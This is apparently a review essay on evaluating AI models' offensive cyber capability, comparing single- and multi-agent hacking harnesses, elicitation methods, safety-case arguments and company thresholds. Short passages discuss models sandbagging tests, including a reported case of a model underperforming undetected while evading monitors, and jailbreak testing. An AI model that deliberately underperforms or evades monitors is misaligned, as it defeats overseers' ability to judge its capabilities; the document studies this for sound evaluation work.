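An executor agent that starts with a fresh context doesn't carry old output from a long session, and a mistaken idea in one agent's context doesn't mislead the others. These benefits may be shrinking. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated penetration testing, reports that stronger models have eased the context limits that multi-agent systems were meant to address. In its own CTF tests, single-agent systems could outperform most multi-agent ones.

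The drawback of separate contexts is that each agent lacks any information the others don't pass on. On one cryptography puzzle, each new D-CIPHER executor had to re-examine files from the previous one, which eventually led to errors. EnIGMA, a single agent, solved the same puzzle by repeatedly improving one script.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) explains this loss with the data processing inequality. If X is the evidence that one agent has, M is a message it writes from that evidence and Y is the right answer, then

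I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can't reveal more about the answer than the evidence behind it. The inequality describes an ideal reader, though, and a real model may do better with a good summary than with 100,000 tokens of raw output.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) measured how much accuracy drops when evidence is split among agents, using a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Five agents each held part of the evidence for a question with four possible answers. A single agent that read all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time, while the five agents were right 18.2% of the time after discussion. Guessing would give 25%, but the evidence that all five agents had in common pointed to a wrong answer. All five agents disclosed all of their private evidence on only 6% of the questions. Stronger models may be better at sharing evidence.

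Reading messages also uses tokens. If every agent reads every other agent's message, five agents read 20 messages per round and nine agents read 72. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which tested teams of up to nine, likewise found that communication overhead grew faster than the number of agents.

### D-CIPHER against single agents

David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, trace hacking by teams of agents to a 2024 paper. The research group behind that paper had already built single agents that attacked websites, and it reported that teams did better on flaws the agents had not been told about.

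D-CIPHER followed in February 2025. It adds an "auto-prompter", an extra instance that explores the puzzle and writes the planner's first prompt. These are its results on the 200 puzzles of NYU CTF Bench:

| Setup | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Simple single agent | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| EnIGMA, a single agent with more elaborate tools | 13.5% | 9.5% |
| D-CIPHER | 19.0% | 10.5% |
| D-CIPHER without the auto-prompter | 22.0% | 9.5% |
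| D-CIPHER without the planner | 14.0% | 9.0% |

The comparison with EnIGMA is weak because Udeshi and colleagues took EnIGMA's scores from an earlier paper. When they reran the simple agent with newer versions of the models, its scores came close to EnIGMA's, so some of D-CIPHER's lead may also come from newer models.

The last row is a better control because it removes only the planner. A single executor worked from the auto-prompter's prompt, with the same model and the same $3 limit per puzzle. With the planner, Claude solved ten more puzzles and GPT-4o solved three more. Run-to-run variation could plausibly shift the total by four or five puzzles, as with CRAKEN on the same benchmark, so Claude's gain is probably real and GPT-4o's may be due to chance. The limits were still not quite equal, because a lone executor had to stop after 100 rounds, while the team got 100 rounds for every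 executor it started.

These models are now out of date. Milner and colleagues ran D-CIPHER with six models from 2026, again with a $3 limit, and the median model recovered the flag in 36% of its *Cybench* runs. One of the six, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 74% of nearly the same puzzles in Kassianik and colleagues' tests, which used a different harness and a $2.10 limit. The two studies differ in other ways too, but D-CIPHER's team design, which dates from 2025, may now be holding strong models back.

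### The CSI study

In the five-harness study from May 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also ran four of the harnesses as a team, using the same model (alias2-mini) and the same 33 *Cybench* puzzles.

| Setup | Solved | Cost | Tokens | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 | $5,122 | 1.02 billion | 26.8 |
| Codex | 15 | $1,713 | 0.34 billion | 18.4 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 | $970 | 0.19 billion | 21.9 |
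| GCAI | 10 | $1,279 | 0.30 billion | 30.4 |
| CAI | 7 | $727 | 0.16 billion | 15.9 |
| Four in parallel, no communication | 17 | $7,322 | 1.47 billion | 24.0 |
| The same four, sharing findings | 19 | $5,480 | 1.10 billion | 20.2 |

The team consisted of Claude Code, Codex, GCAI and CAI. Each agent had its own copy of the target, and the first correct flag ended the run for all four. In the sharing version, they also had a common notes file. For the first half of the time limit, the control software instructed every agent except CAI to read the file and post its own findings. It left out CAI because CAI had ignored these instructions before. Codex wrote to the file the most, and GCAI read it the most.

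Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that the best harness combines different ones that share their findings. The team that shared findings solved the most puzzles and cost 25% less than the team that didn't share, but the evidence that sharing caused the improvement is weak.

The difference of two puzzles is well within sampling error. If reruns changed 13% of outcomes, as in Liu and Han's coding tests, two identical campaigns would have different outcomes on about four of the 33 puzzles, and their totals would typically differ by about two.

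The record of which agent found each flag is stronger evidence against a benefit from sharing. In both campaigns, GCAI won seven puzzles, Claude Code four and Codex four. CAI won two in the silent campaign and four in the sharing one, which accounts for the whole difference between the totals of 17 and 19. CAI never read the notes file or wrote to it, so other agents' findings can't explain its extra wins.

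Sharing could still have helped on individual puzzles. The paper lists five puzzles that the sharing team won and the silent team didn't, and Claude Code and Codex won two of them. However, these lists don't match the team totals. The paper lists only one puzzle that the sharing team lost relative to the silent team's 17, which would give the sharing team 21 puzzles rather than 19.

The lower cost isn't separate evidence for sharing either, because extra solves save time and money whatever caused them. A correct flag stops all four agents, so the silent team took 5.7 minutes on average for a solved puzzle and 83.8 for an unsolved one. At those averages, two more solves would save about 2.6 hours of the 3.8-hour difference between the two campaigns. At the silent team's average hourly cost, that would be about $800 of the $1,842 saved. The dollar figures are also uncertain. The main results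 give $5,122 for Claude Code alone, while an appendix gives $1,431 but describes the main figure as definitive.

The case for combining different harnesses also has problems. Working alone, Codex and CAI each solved one puzzle that none of the other four harnesses could solve. But the silent team missed Codex's puzzle even though it included Codex, and the sharing team missed CAI's even though it included CAI, so these unique successes may have been luck. CAI's low solo score also partly reflects its tighter spending and turn limits.

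However, GCAI had an advantage because a language model had repeatedly rewritten it, keeping each new version only if it scored better on *Cybench* "training items". GCAI won the most puzzles in both team campaigns, so a team including it might do less well on an unfamiliar benchmark. All but one of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, the company behind the model and CSI, so an outside replication would be especially useful.

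### A control that isolates coordination

To separate the effects, an evaluator can run four setups on the same tasks with the same model:

- S₀: one agent with its ordinary budget
- S₁: one agent with the team's total token budget
- S₂: as many agents as the team has, with the same total budget but no communication
- S₃: the communicating team

The team's gain over one ordinary run then splits into three parts:

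S₃ − S₀ = (S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) + (S₃ − S₂)

The first part is the effect of a larger budget, the second is the effect of dividing it among several agents, and the third is the effect of communication. In S₁, the agent can spend the budget on one long run or on several attempts. The better option depends on the task, so the evaluator should choose between them using separate practice tasks.

It is hard to give a team of agents and its baseline exactly equal resources, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that this isn't always necessary. A team deserves credit for a gain only if it outperforms a baseline that used at least as many resources. A baseline that does at least as well as the team with no more resources is enough to rule out a gain.

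In the CSI study, with Codex as the single agent, S₀ is 15, S₂ is 17 and S₃ is 19. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues didn't run S₁. The sharing team used 3.2 times as many tokens as Codex, so S₁ would be roughly three Codex attempts per puzzle. The closest available result comes from a separate test with different limits, in which alias2-mini solved 16 puzzles with three attempts. Using 16 as a rough value for S₁, the gain of four puzzles would split into one from more attempts, one from dividing the work among different harnesses, and two from communication. However, the two credited to communication are the two extra wins by CAI, which didn't communicate.

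Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe the sharing team as a 27% improvement over Claude Code "at comparable cost". That is accurate, but Codex solved as many puzzles as Claude Code for a third of the money. Four separate Codex runs per puzzle would have cost at most $6,852, less than the silent team. If Codex had a 5% chance per attempt on each of the 18 puzzles it missed, three more attempts at each would add between two and three solves on average, enough to match the silent team without combining harnesses.

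The comparison between the two teams satisfies Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, since the silent team used more tokens, money and time than the sharing team, but it lacks repetition. Because 13% of outcomes change between runs, an evaluator would need about nine repeats of both campaigns to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two puzzles. This would cost about $115,000 at the study's prices. Using puzzles that the model solves only some of the time would cost less, because puzzles it always or never solves provide little information about the effect of sharing.

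The evaluator also has to decide which tokens to count. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) matches only the tokens agents write, including their reasoning and their messages to each other. In its pilot, a single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, so matching total tokens would mostly have penalized the team for reading the same prompts several times. Counting only written tokens is reasonable for studying how agents think together, but an attacker also pays for the repeated prompts. In the CSI study, the sharing team wrote 4.8 times as many tokens as Codex, so by this measure S₁ would be nearly five Codex attempts instead of three.

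### Studies with closer controls

David and Gervais ran something close to this control on cyber tasks. They tested five arrangements with three models in 600 runs on 20 small programs, each with one planted flaw. Agents had to find the flaw and confirm it with a working test. The total costs here are the paper's cost per confirmed flaw multiplied by the number confirmed.

| Arrangement | Flaws confirmed | Total cost |
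|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.8% | $3.5 |
| Three agents, no communication | 64.2% | $11.0 |
| Three agents that vote | 45.8% | $11.7 |
| Planner with specialists | 36.7% | $5.1 |
| Two branches with a planner | 51.7% | $9.6 |

The three silent agents were copies of the single agent, so their 13-point lead comes from having two more attempts. The lead was 20 points when the agents couldn't see the program's source code and 7 points when they could. The voting team cost slightly more than the silent one and scored 18 points lower.

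This doesn't show that communication is harmful in general, because both coordination rules discarded ideas that a lone agent would have tried. The voting agents could test only the most popular suspicion and one runner-up, and the planner's team tested only the planner's first choice, while each silent agent could work through its whole list. The models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4, are also well behind those of late 2026.

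Bouchari and colleagues found a benefit from specialist roles. They ran GPT-5 three times on each of 30 web puzzles in each of three setups: a lone executor, an executor with an evaluator, and a full team that added a planner. Each setup solved 19 puzzles at least once, but the lone executor succeeded in 45 of its 90 runs, the pair in 50 and the full team in 53. The full team took almost three times as long but cost less, at $0.59 per run compared with $0.90, because it went off track less and gave up sooner on puzzles it couldn't solve.

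The gain from 45 to 53 is larger than run-to-run variation would usually produce on these puzzles, and the single agent spent more money. This is reasonable evidence that the team's structure helped, at least with GPT-5. It doesn't show that separate contexts were necessary, because a single agent told to write a plan first might have gained as much.

Larger gains often come from less equal comparisons. *When LLMs Team Up* (2026) reports that a team of specialist agents using GPT-5 had CTF success rates 28 to 40 percentage points higher than a single agent. Only the team had a validator, which fed failed ideas back into the next round. A fairer test would give the single agent the same validator.

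*COHORT* (2026), a study of automated defence, found that a team of agents produced a working fix in 46.7% of attempts, compared with 10.7% for a single agent, but each team attempt cost about five times as much. For about the same cost, a single agent could make five attempts. If those attempts were independent, it would have about a 43% chance of at least one success, so most of the gap could disappear.

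Outside cybersecurity, controls of this kind have removed many apparent gains from using teams of agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies, most of them sceptical of multi-agent systems, and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the team did no better than a baseline that combined several independent answers. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* found that one agent matched or beat teams when both had the same number of thinking tokens.

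These results may not fully carry over to hacking, because agents working on a live target run commands that reveal different things, which they can then share. Discussion can't add any information when every agent has the same question and the same facts. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) derives conditions under which a team should beat one agent on the same total budget. Teams do better when their messages can carry more information and their members tend not to fail together, but four copies of one model are likely to share many failures.

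### When a vendor's agent starts its own helpers

Commercial coding agents that can start subagents without being asked don't always do so. Bouchari and colleagues also found that Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 rarely started subagents, even on a puzzle that required several simultaneous actions. Newer versions may behave differently.

The most reliable way to detect subagents is to route every model request through a logging program outside the agent, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did. A subagent appears in the log as a request whose history doesn't continue any earlier conversation. Context compaction can also produce such a request, but the old conversation ends after compaction, while a parent agent normally resumes its conversation when the subagent returns. The tool calls that start subagents provide a second check.

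Each request in the log needs a label for its run, its context and the context that started it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had to reconstruct some costs because a shared counter corrupted the originals, and they warn that the reconstructed figures may include traffic from concurrent activity. Milner and colleagues make a team's run readable by inserting each executor's steps into the planner's log where the planner delegated the task. The evaluator can then see which agent found a clue and whether the clue reached the other agents.

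The budget has to cover subagents too. A limit of 100 turns on the main conversation doesn't restrict a subagent with its own turn counter. D-CIPHER's $3 limit applied to all agents combined. An evaluator can enforce a combined limit on a commercial agent by having the logging program block further requests once total spending reaches the cap.

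## Choosing the setting to fit the question

When an evaluator can control the harness, budget, information, weights and number of agents, the right combination to test depends on what the score will be used for.

| Question | Setting that fits | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| What does an ordinary user get? | The vendor's current product, with safeguards on and realistic prompts | Success in one attempt, or uplift |
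| What could a skilled attacker build? | The strongest harness the evaluator can find or make, with the attacker's budget, data and access | Best-harness rate |
| Which of two models is stronger? | The same settings for both, ideally in several harnesses | The difference in each harness |
| Has a model crossed a risk threshold? | Anything that the wording of the threshold allows | The highest score, plus a margin |

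A setting that suits one question can give the wrong answer to another. AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens works well for tracking progress over time, but it would be a poor basis for a decision about a risk threshold, because the newest models can do much more with more tokens. The joint test of Kimi K3 was a reasonable way to compare it with closed models, but it didn't measure what an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning the downloaded weights.

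Results from a strong setting can mislead too. OpenAI notes that the cyber results it published before releasing GPT-6 Astra reflect the access it gives through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work, not the default product. In separate jailbreak tests, which try to trick the model into giving harmful cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests. This figure doesn't show exactly what a user would get either, because the tests leave out the additional filters OpenAI uses in production, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

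### The argument from inability

Developers often argue that a model is safe to release because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm, even if it tries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls this an inability argument. For deliberate misuse, it runs as follows:

1. The model failed the test tasks in the evaluator's setting.
2. The evaluator got at least as much out of the model as the attacker would.
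3. Therefore, the attacker would fail those tasks too.

If Sₑ is the evaluator's score, Sₐ is the score the attacker would get and T is the score that would cause concern, the argument is

Sₑ < T and Sₐ ≤ Sₑ, so Sₐ < T

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic can dispute only whether the premises are true or whether failing the tasks means failing at a real attack.

A model with a 25% chance of success on each run will fail ten runs in a row about 6% of the time, so ten failures don't prove that it can't do the task.

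The claim about elicitation is harder to support because nobody can observe the attacker's score in advance. An evaluator can, however, compare their own setting with the attacker's part by part. The claim is plausible if the evaluator has a better harness, a bigger budget, better information and the same access to the weights. If the attacker has better data but less money, the evaluator can conclude very little from the comparison.

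#### A template for the full argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition that limits the claim to "a given application in a given operating environment", so a safety case for a chat product doesn't automatically cover the same model in an agent harness.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI, sets out the inability argument for cyberattacks. In its main example, a technical person without security expertise uses a model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up.

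The developer tests this with CTF puzzles and sets the pass mark by estimating how well people at each level would do without the model. It also has to argue that the puzzles are a good substitute for the real attack and that the test didn't under-elicit the model.

Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation when the attackers being modeled are unsophisticated. For the most capable attackers, they call for state-of-the-art elicitation, which usually includes tools, agent harnesses and fine-tuning as well as better prompts. Evaluators should keep improving the elicitation on a separate set of practice tasks until spurious failures stop and further work brings little gain. Independent reviewers should then check the documentation and the records of individual runs.

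The template also lists ways this could fail. Some attackers have reasons to keep their improvements secret, and a state may have a private database of vulnerabilities that makes better training material than anything the evaluator has. Goemans and colleagues suggest allowing for this with a conservative threshold, but that helps only if the evaluator has some idea of how large the hidden advantage could be.

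They also acknowledge that the template treats each claim as simply true or false, and suggest giving each one a probability. Suppose an evaluator is 90% confident that the tasks are representative, 80% confident that the elicitation matched the attacker's, and 95% confident that the model wasn't sandbagging. If these judgements are independent, the chance that all three are right is

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 68%

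Each step looks fairly safe, but there is nearly a one in three chance that at least one is wrong.

#### Attackers and the model's own behaviour

Testing a model with as much effort as an attacker would use addresses only part of the risk. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes human-bounding from generalization-bounding elicitation. The first estimates the most a person could get out of the model, for example by building a harness or fine-tuning it. The second estimates how dangerously the model might perform if something in real use brings out behaviour that didn't appear in the tests.

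To bound what attackers can do, an evaluator compares their labour and skill with the red team's. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists it represents. When researchers publish a better harness, the red team can repeat the tests with it. This works as long as the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can respond to a worrying result. If the weights are public, attackers can apply every later improvement to them, and Redwood Research doubts that a developer can find a substitute for the entire machine learning research community.

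A larger red team doesn't necessarily help if the model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. Evaluators can no longer assume that models are incapable of such sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered the models of the time very unlikely to have this ability, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade their monitors. This doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted.

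Fine-tuning can provide some evidence against sandbagging, as the experiments with deliberately hidden abilities showed. But Redwood Research points out that models may do best with strategies people wouldn't use, so training them to imitate human demonstrations could leave some of their ability hidden.

### Turning an attacker into a setting

The elicitation premise can be checked only for a particular kind of attacker. An attacker's skill mainly affects the harness, their money affects the budget, their data affects retrieval and fine-tuning, and their access to the weights determines whether they can train the model or remove its refusals. The profiles below are illustrative.

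| | Novice | Skilled criminal group | State agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Vendor's product or an unmodified public harness | Several public harnesses, adapted to the target | Custom harnesses and teams of agents |
| Money | Tens of dollars per target | Thousands of dollars per target | Enough to continue until the score stops rising |
| Data | Open web | Open web, product manuals and records of earlier attacks | The same, plus private vulnerability data |
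| Weights | Closed models with safeguards, or open models that others have modified | Open models that the group fine-tunes itself | The same, plus possibly stolen closed weights |

The setting should also fit the target. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes targets that an attacker can reset, such as a program on their own computer, from those that keep a record of earlier attempts, such as a login page that locks the account after several failures. An evaluator should therefore allow many attempts if the target can be reset and only one if it keeps a record.

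#### What an attacker can do for $36

Wei and colleagues also measured how much an attacker could improve an agent with 8 hours of computing on an H100, a data-centre chip. They estimated the cost at under $36. The attacker in this study had no outside knowledge and no stronger model to learn from, only a signal showing whether each attempt had succeeded. The researchers tried five methods:

- making more attempts at each puzzle
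- allowing more rounds of interaction in each attempt
- having the model rewrite the task prompt after each failure
- fine-tuning the model on its own successful runs
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow and test each version on practice puzzles

The starting agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct and solved 58% of 36 test puzzles from InterCode-CTF in one attempt of up to 20 rounds. The best result within the budget was a success rate above 81%, a relative improvement of more than 40%. Rewriting the prompt worked best, better than repeating the same attempt.

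Part of the gain arises because the highest scores count a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, while the 58% score allows only one attempt. An attacker with only one chance at the target can't get that benefit. They can still fine-tune the model or redesign its workflow beforehand, but both require practice targets and more computing, so they help less on a small budget.

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on only 33 successful runs from the practice puzzles, and five passes through them improved its results on the test puzzles. With ten passes, the model's solutions became less varied, which made repeated attempts less useful.

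The puzzles came from a competition for high school students, and the model is long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about current capability. The study is better evidence about cost, because almost any attacker could afford $36. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators increase the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and that they show it has stopped.

#### An agent that rewrites its own harness

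A score that has stopped rising can still be well below what the model could reach. In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) started with a minimal agent and let it revise its own harness after each failure, without changing the model's weights.

After a failed run, the model summarises the log, identifies what went wrong and scores how close the run came to success. It then edits up to four parts of the harness: the general strategy, the rules for using the command line, the output filter and a library of security techniques. The software keeps the most promising versions, creates several variants of each and tries again, with at most 16 runs per target.

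Fan and colleagues compared this with 16 independent runs of the original agent. The table averages their results for four models: DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-235B. AutoPenBench contains 33 penetration-testing tasks, and CVEBench contains 40 known flaws in real software.

| Test | One plain attempt | 16 plain attempts | CyberEvolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF Bench | 19.3% | 25.7% | 38.1% |
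| AutoPenBench | 32.4% | 44.7% | 65.9% |
| CVEBench, flaw not described | 14.9% | 16.9% | 30.6% |
| CVEBench, flaw described | 18.9% | 30.6% | 37.5% |

Going from 4 to 16 plain attempts added only 1.4 percentage points on average, but CyberEvolver added another 13.6 points with the same maximum number of runs. The harness rather than the model was limiting the score, though an evaluator who saw only the plain attempts could reasonably have concluded that the score had levelled off.

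Both methods had the same number of attempts, which is a better control than most harness studies have. CyberEvolver also used 17.5% fewer tokens than the plain agent. Some of that difference may come from CyberEvolver stopping as soon as it solved a target, if the plain agent's total includes all 16 runs on every target.

The gains ranged from 5 to 39 points. The largest were on AutoPenBench, where each task is worth 3 points. The method needs a target that the attacker can try repeatedly, and Fan and colleagues didn't test whether an improved harness would help on a different target. The four models are behind the frontier of late 2026, and a stronger model might already avoid many of the mistakes that CyberEvolver corrects.

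### A margin for later improvements

A released model can become more capable in practice without any change to its weights, because people build better harnesses and running it for longer becomes cheaper. Some evaluators therefore require the score to stay below the threshold by a margin m:

Sₑ + m < T

In March 2024, METR tried to estimate a suitable margin. It tested agents based on GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as fixing servers and answering research questions. Only two were about cybersecurity. The original GPT-4, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, solved about 5% of the tasks. OpenAI's later training raised this by 26 percentage points. METR then added better prompts and tools, and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. Together these added another 8 points, but this gain was not statistically significant.

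METR tentatively concluded that it wasn't easy to make a well-trained model much more capable with modest extra work, but it expected that substantial room for improvement remained. Later cyber results support that expectation, since CyberEvolver and *Incalmo* each produced gains too large for an 8-point margin to cover.

A fixed margin of points is therefore a poor general rule. A model that scores 0% on an all-or-nothing test might need only one small fix to score high, or it might lack several skills the test requires. Partial scores and logs help distinguish these cases. A margin based on the largest gains that researchers have found on similar tasks would be easier to defend than one based on general agent tasks.

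The margin also has to last until someone can test the model again. Suppose the threshold is 50%, the model scores 35%, and better methods add 3 points a month. The 15-point margin would last five months. The developer of a closed model could retest it after three months and strengthen its safeguards if necessary. If the weights are public, the margin has to last as long as people might use the model.

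### How strong should elicitation be?

One objection to strong elicitation is that most attackers will never use the best available setting. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a capability score doesn't measure whether attackers would adopt a technique or how much harm it would do. Adoption depends partly on whether the technique saves attackers money, lets them attack more targets, is easy to use and avoids existing defences.

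Lukošiūtė and Swanda use the example of phishing, where they suggest that writing the emails probably wasn't the main obstacle to sending more of them. Language models can write convincing emails cheaply, but the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Another group's phishing count fell sharply after a free domain-name service closed.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also wrote 100 realistic technical questions that an attacker might ask a chat assistant, and put them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models answered at least 90% of the questions, and were right between 33% and 55% of the time. Lukošiūtė and Swanda nevertheless judged the risk to be moderate, because the help mainly sped up known techniques for people who already had some expertise. Their judgement was about simple question answering with models that are now very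 old, so it is of little use for assessing the agents of late 2026, which can carry out much of an attack themselves.

However, an evaluator who tests only what most attackers do today may miss methods that spread within months. Downloading a good harness takes much less skill than building one, and Fan and colleagues, for example, released CyberEvolver's code. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by only months, so access to strong models also spreads quickly.

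An invented example shows how both objections can be right. Suppose a model succeeds in 60% of attacks with the best harness and 5% with an ordinary one. If 1% of attackers use the best harness, the overall success rate is

0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 5% ≈ 5.6%

Using the 60% figure to predict current attacks would overstate the success rate almost elevenfold. But if the share of attackers with the best harness rises to 50% within a year, the overall success rate will be 32.5%, far above the 5% figure.

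An estimate of harm in the next few months should therefore start from ordinary use and adoption data. A decision to release weights should start from the success rate with the best harness, because the developer can't reverse the release if a better harness becomes popular. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that broad capability testing could serve as an early warning, but argue that researchers with limited time must still choose which threats to study first. Limited time is a good reason to choose tasks carefully, but it doesn't justify weak elicitation on those tasks.

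### What codes and company thresholds require

#### The EU code

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, favours strong elicitation. Companies that sign it recognise that they will often have to use "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. That exception rarely applies to capability tests, because a model's failure in a weak setting is seldom enough to rule out the risk.

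Signatories also recognise that risk assessment should consider the software people can reasonably be expected to combine with the model, and the computing power available when it runs. If people will use a model as an agent, it would therefore be hard to defend testing it without an agent harness or with a very small token budget.

The code allows simpler tests between full assessments. Companies choose when to run these tests, such as when the computing power or tools available to the model change. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the risk tiers that companies define must also include safety margins.

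#### Company frameworks

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the cyber thresholds of six of the Forum's member companies as of January 2026. Most include some version of two concerns: that a model could help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and that it could carry out complete attacks without human help.

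These concerns call for different tests. The concern about novices requires an uplift study with a control group. Amazon's threshold specifies help beyond "other publicly available research or tools", so the control group would need access to those. The concern about autonomous attacks requires an agent working alone in a strong harness. Meta's threshold involves a corporate network with good security, such as fully patched software, so success on a weakly defended range like The Last Ones wouldn't show that a model had crossed it.

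The Forum describes testing a model before the developer adds safeguards, to find its maximum capability; afterward, to see how well the safeguards work; and close to release. It also acknowledges that companies have no standard way to elicit capability, which makes their results hard to compare. The frameworks mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-resourced ones, although Microsoft's highest threshold does mention them. An evaluator who tests only the setup a novice would use could therefore satisfy much of the frameworks' wording without measuring what a state could do with the model.

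#### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of complete attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

The first condition in the Forum's copy of the threshold refers to a "tool-augmented model". OpenAI left that phrase out of the condition in its August and September 2026 announcements, but described GPT-6 Astra as meeting the threshold "with the right tools and access". A chat baseline would therefore be the wrong test under either wording. The harness can include powerful tools, but a person can't guide the agent through the attack. Giving the model a detailed plan for the target would also conflict with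 the requirement to give it only a general goal.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It tightened its security controls and paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet them. In effect, a failed inability argument was enough for OpenAI to take these precautions, without proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

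On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working attacks. Two systems are not obviously "many", so the decision also relied on benchmarks and judgement. OpenAI didn't specify in the announcement how much the experts guided the model, which matters because the threshold includes a condition about human intervention.

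Results from outside tests were more mixed. Socket reports that Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and that Astra solved none of the seven challenges in Irregular's hardest tier. The targets and settings differed from OpenAI's, so these results don't contradict OpenAI's. Seven challenges are also a small sample. A model with a 20% chance of solving each one would fail all seven about 21% of the time. OpenAI's successes are stronger evidence than these failures on whether Astra can break into hardened systems at all, but the failures are more informative about how reliably it does so.

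## What a report should state

A report should describe the evaluation setting in a form that other people can check and compare, because readers otherwise can't judge whether the setting suited the question.

### Existing guidance

AISI follows a checklist in its elicitation experiments. Before the main test, researchers choose a baseline, decide on the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They then find and fix glaring failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and work through prompting techniques that could raise the score. They also record the experiments that didn't help, so that colleagues don't repeat them. Publishing these unsuccessful experiments would help outsiders too, because if ten changes to a harness all failed to raise a score, that is some evidence that the score is near the model's limit.

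The checklist mainly covers how to run experiments. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a more direct model for what to publish. It sets out criteria for how AI developers should present tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in their model reports, and a grader gives each criterion one point, half a point or nothing. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with the standard, partly to learn which recommendations developers might find hard to follow. A cyber version would need more detail on harnesses and live targets.

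Official guidance on testing agents is still developing. In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks that covers agents as well as plain language models and includes a section on analysing and reporting results. NAAIMES (2026), the International Network's guide for outside evaluators, refers readers with questions about harness design and isolating test machines to the NIST draft and to METR's example protocol. In August, NIST (2026) released another draft, AI 200-2, and invited comments from evaluators and people who use their reports.

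Gertler and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for reporting the harness. Their record has an entry for each part of the harness, such as its tools, memory and stopping rules, and names the exact model used in each role. A release entry describes what the vendor shipped and which parts can change, while separate run entries describe the starting configuration, any important changes during the run, and the final configuration and outcome. An evaluator who records only "Claude Code 2.0" would miss a project file that changed the agent's instructions, or a permission that someone switched on for one run.

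### The record, item by item

Combining this guidance with the factors that affect cyber scores gives a record of eleven items.

| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | Exact version, provider, test dates, and which refusals and filters were active | Versions differ, and a refusal normally counts as a failure |
| Weights changed | Any training after release, with its data and cost | The training data may resemble the test |
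| Prompts | Full wording, and which tasks the writer had seen | A prompt tuned on the test tasks can contain hints |
| Harness and version | Name, version, local changes, and rules for context, retries and stopping | One product name can cover several arrangements |
| Tools | The tools that were switched on, with their versions | A missing or broken tool can look like missing skill |
| Information access | Web access, document stores and saved sites, with dates | The agent may find the answer instead of working it out |
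| Number of agents | Contexts allowed, contexts the logs show, and whether they communicated | A product may start helpers unasked |
| Budget | Every cap, and what each run used | A low cap can stop a run that would have succeeded |
| Attempts | Runs per task, including runs that never finished | Repetition can make an unreliable model look reliable |
| Scoring | Task version, tasks left out, partial credit, and how attempts combine | The same runs can produce several different scores |
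| Failures inspected | How many failed runs someone read, how they chose them, and what went wrong | Failures can come from the test setup |

The entries have to be specific. Many harnesses support a common standard for connecting tools, but Gertler and colleagues point out that readers can't tell from this which actions an agent could take. Naming "Codex" without a version number might earn half a point on STREAM's scale.

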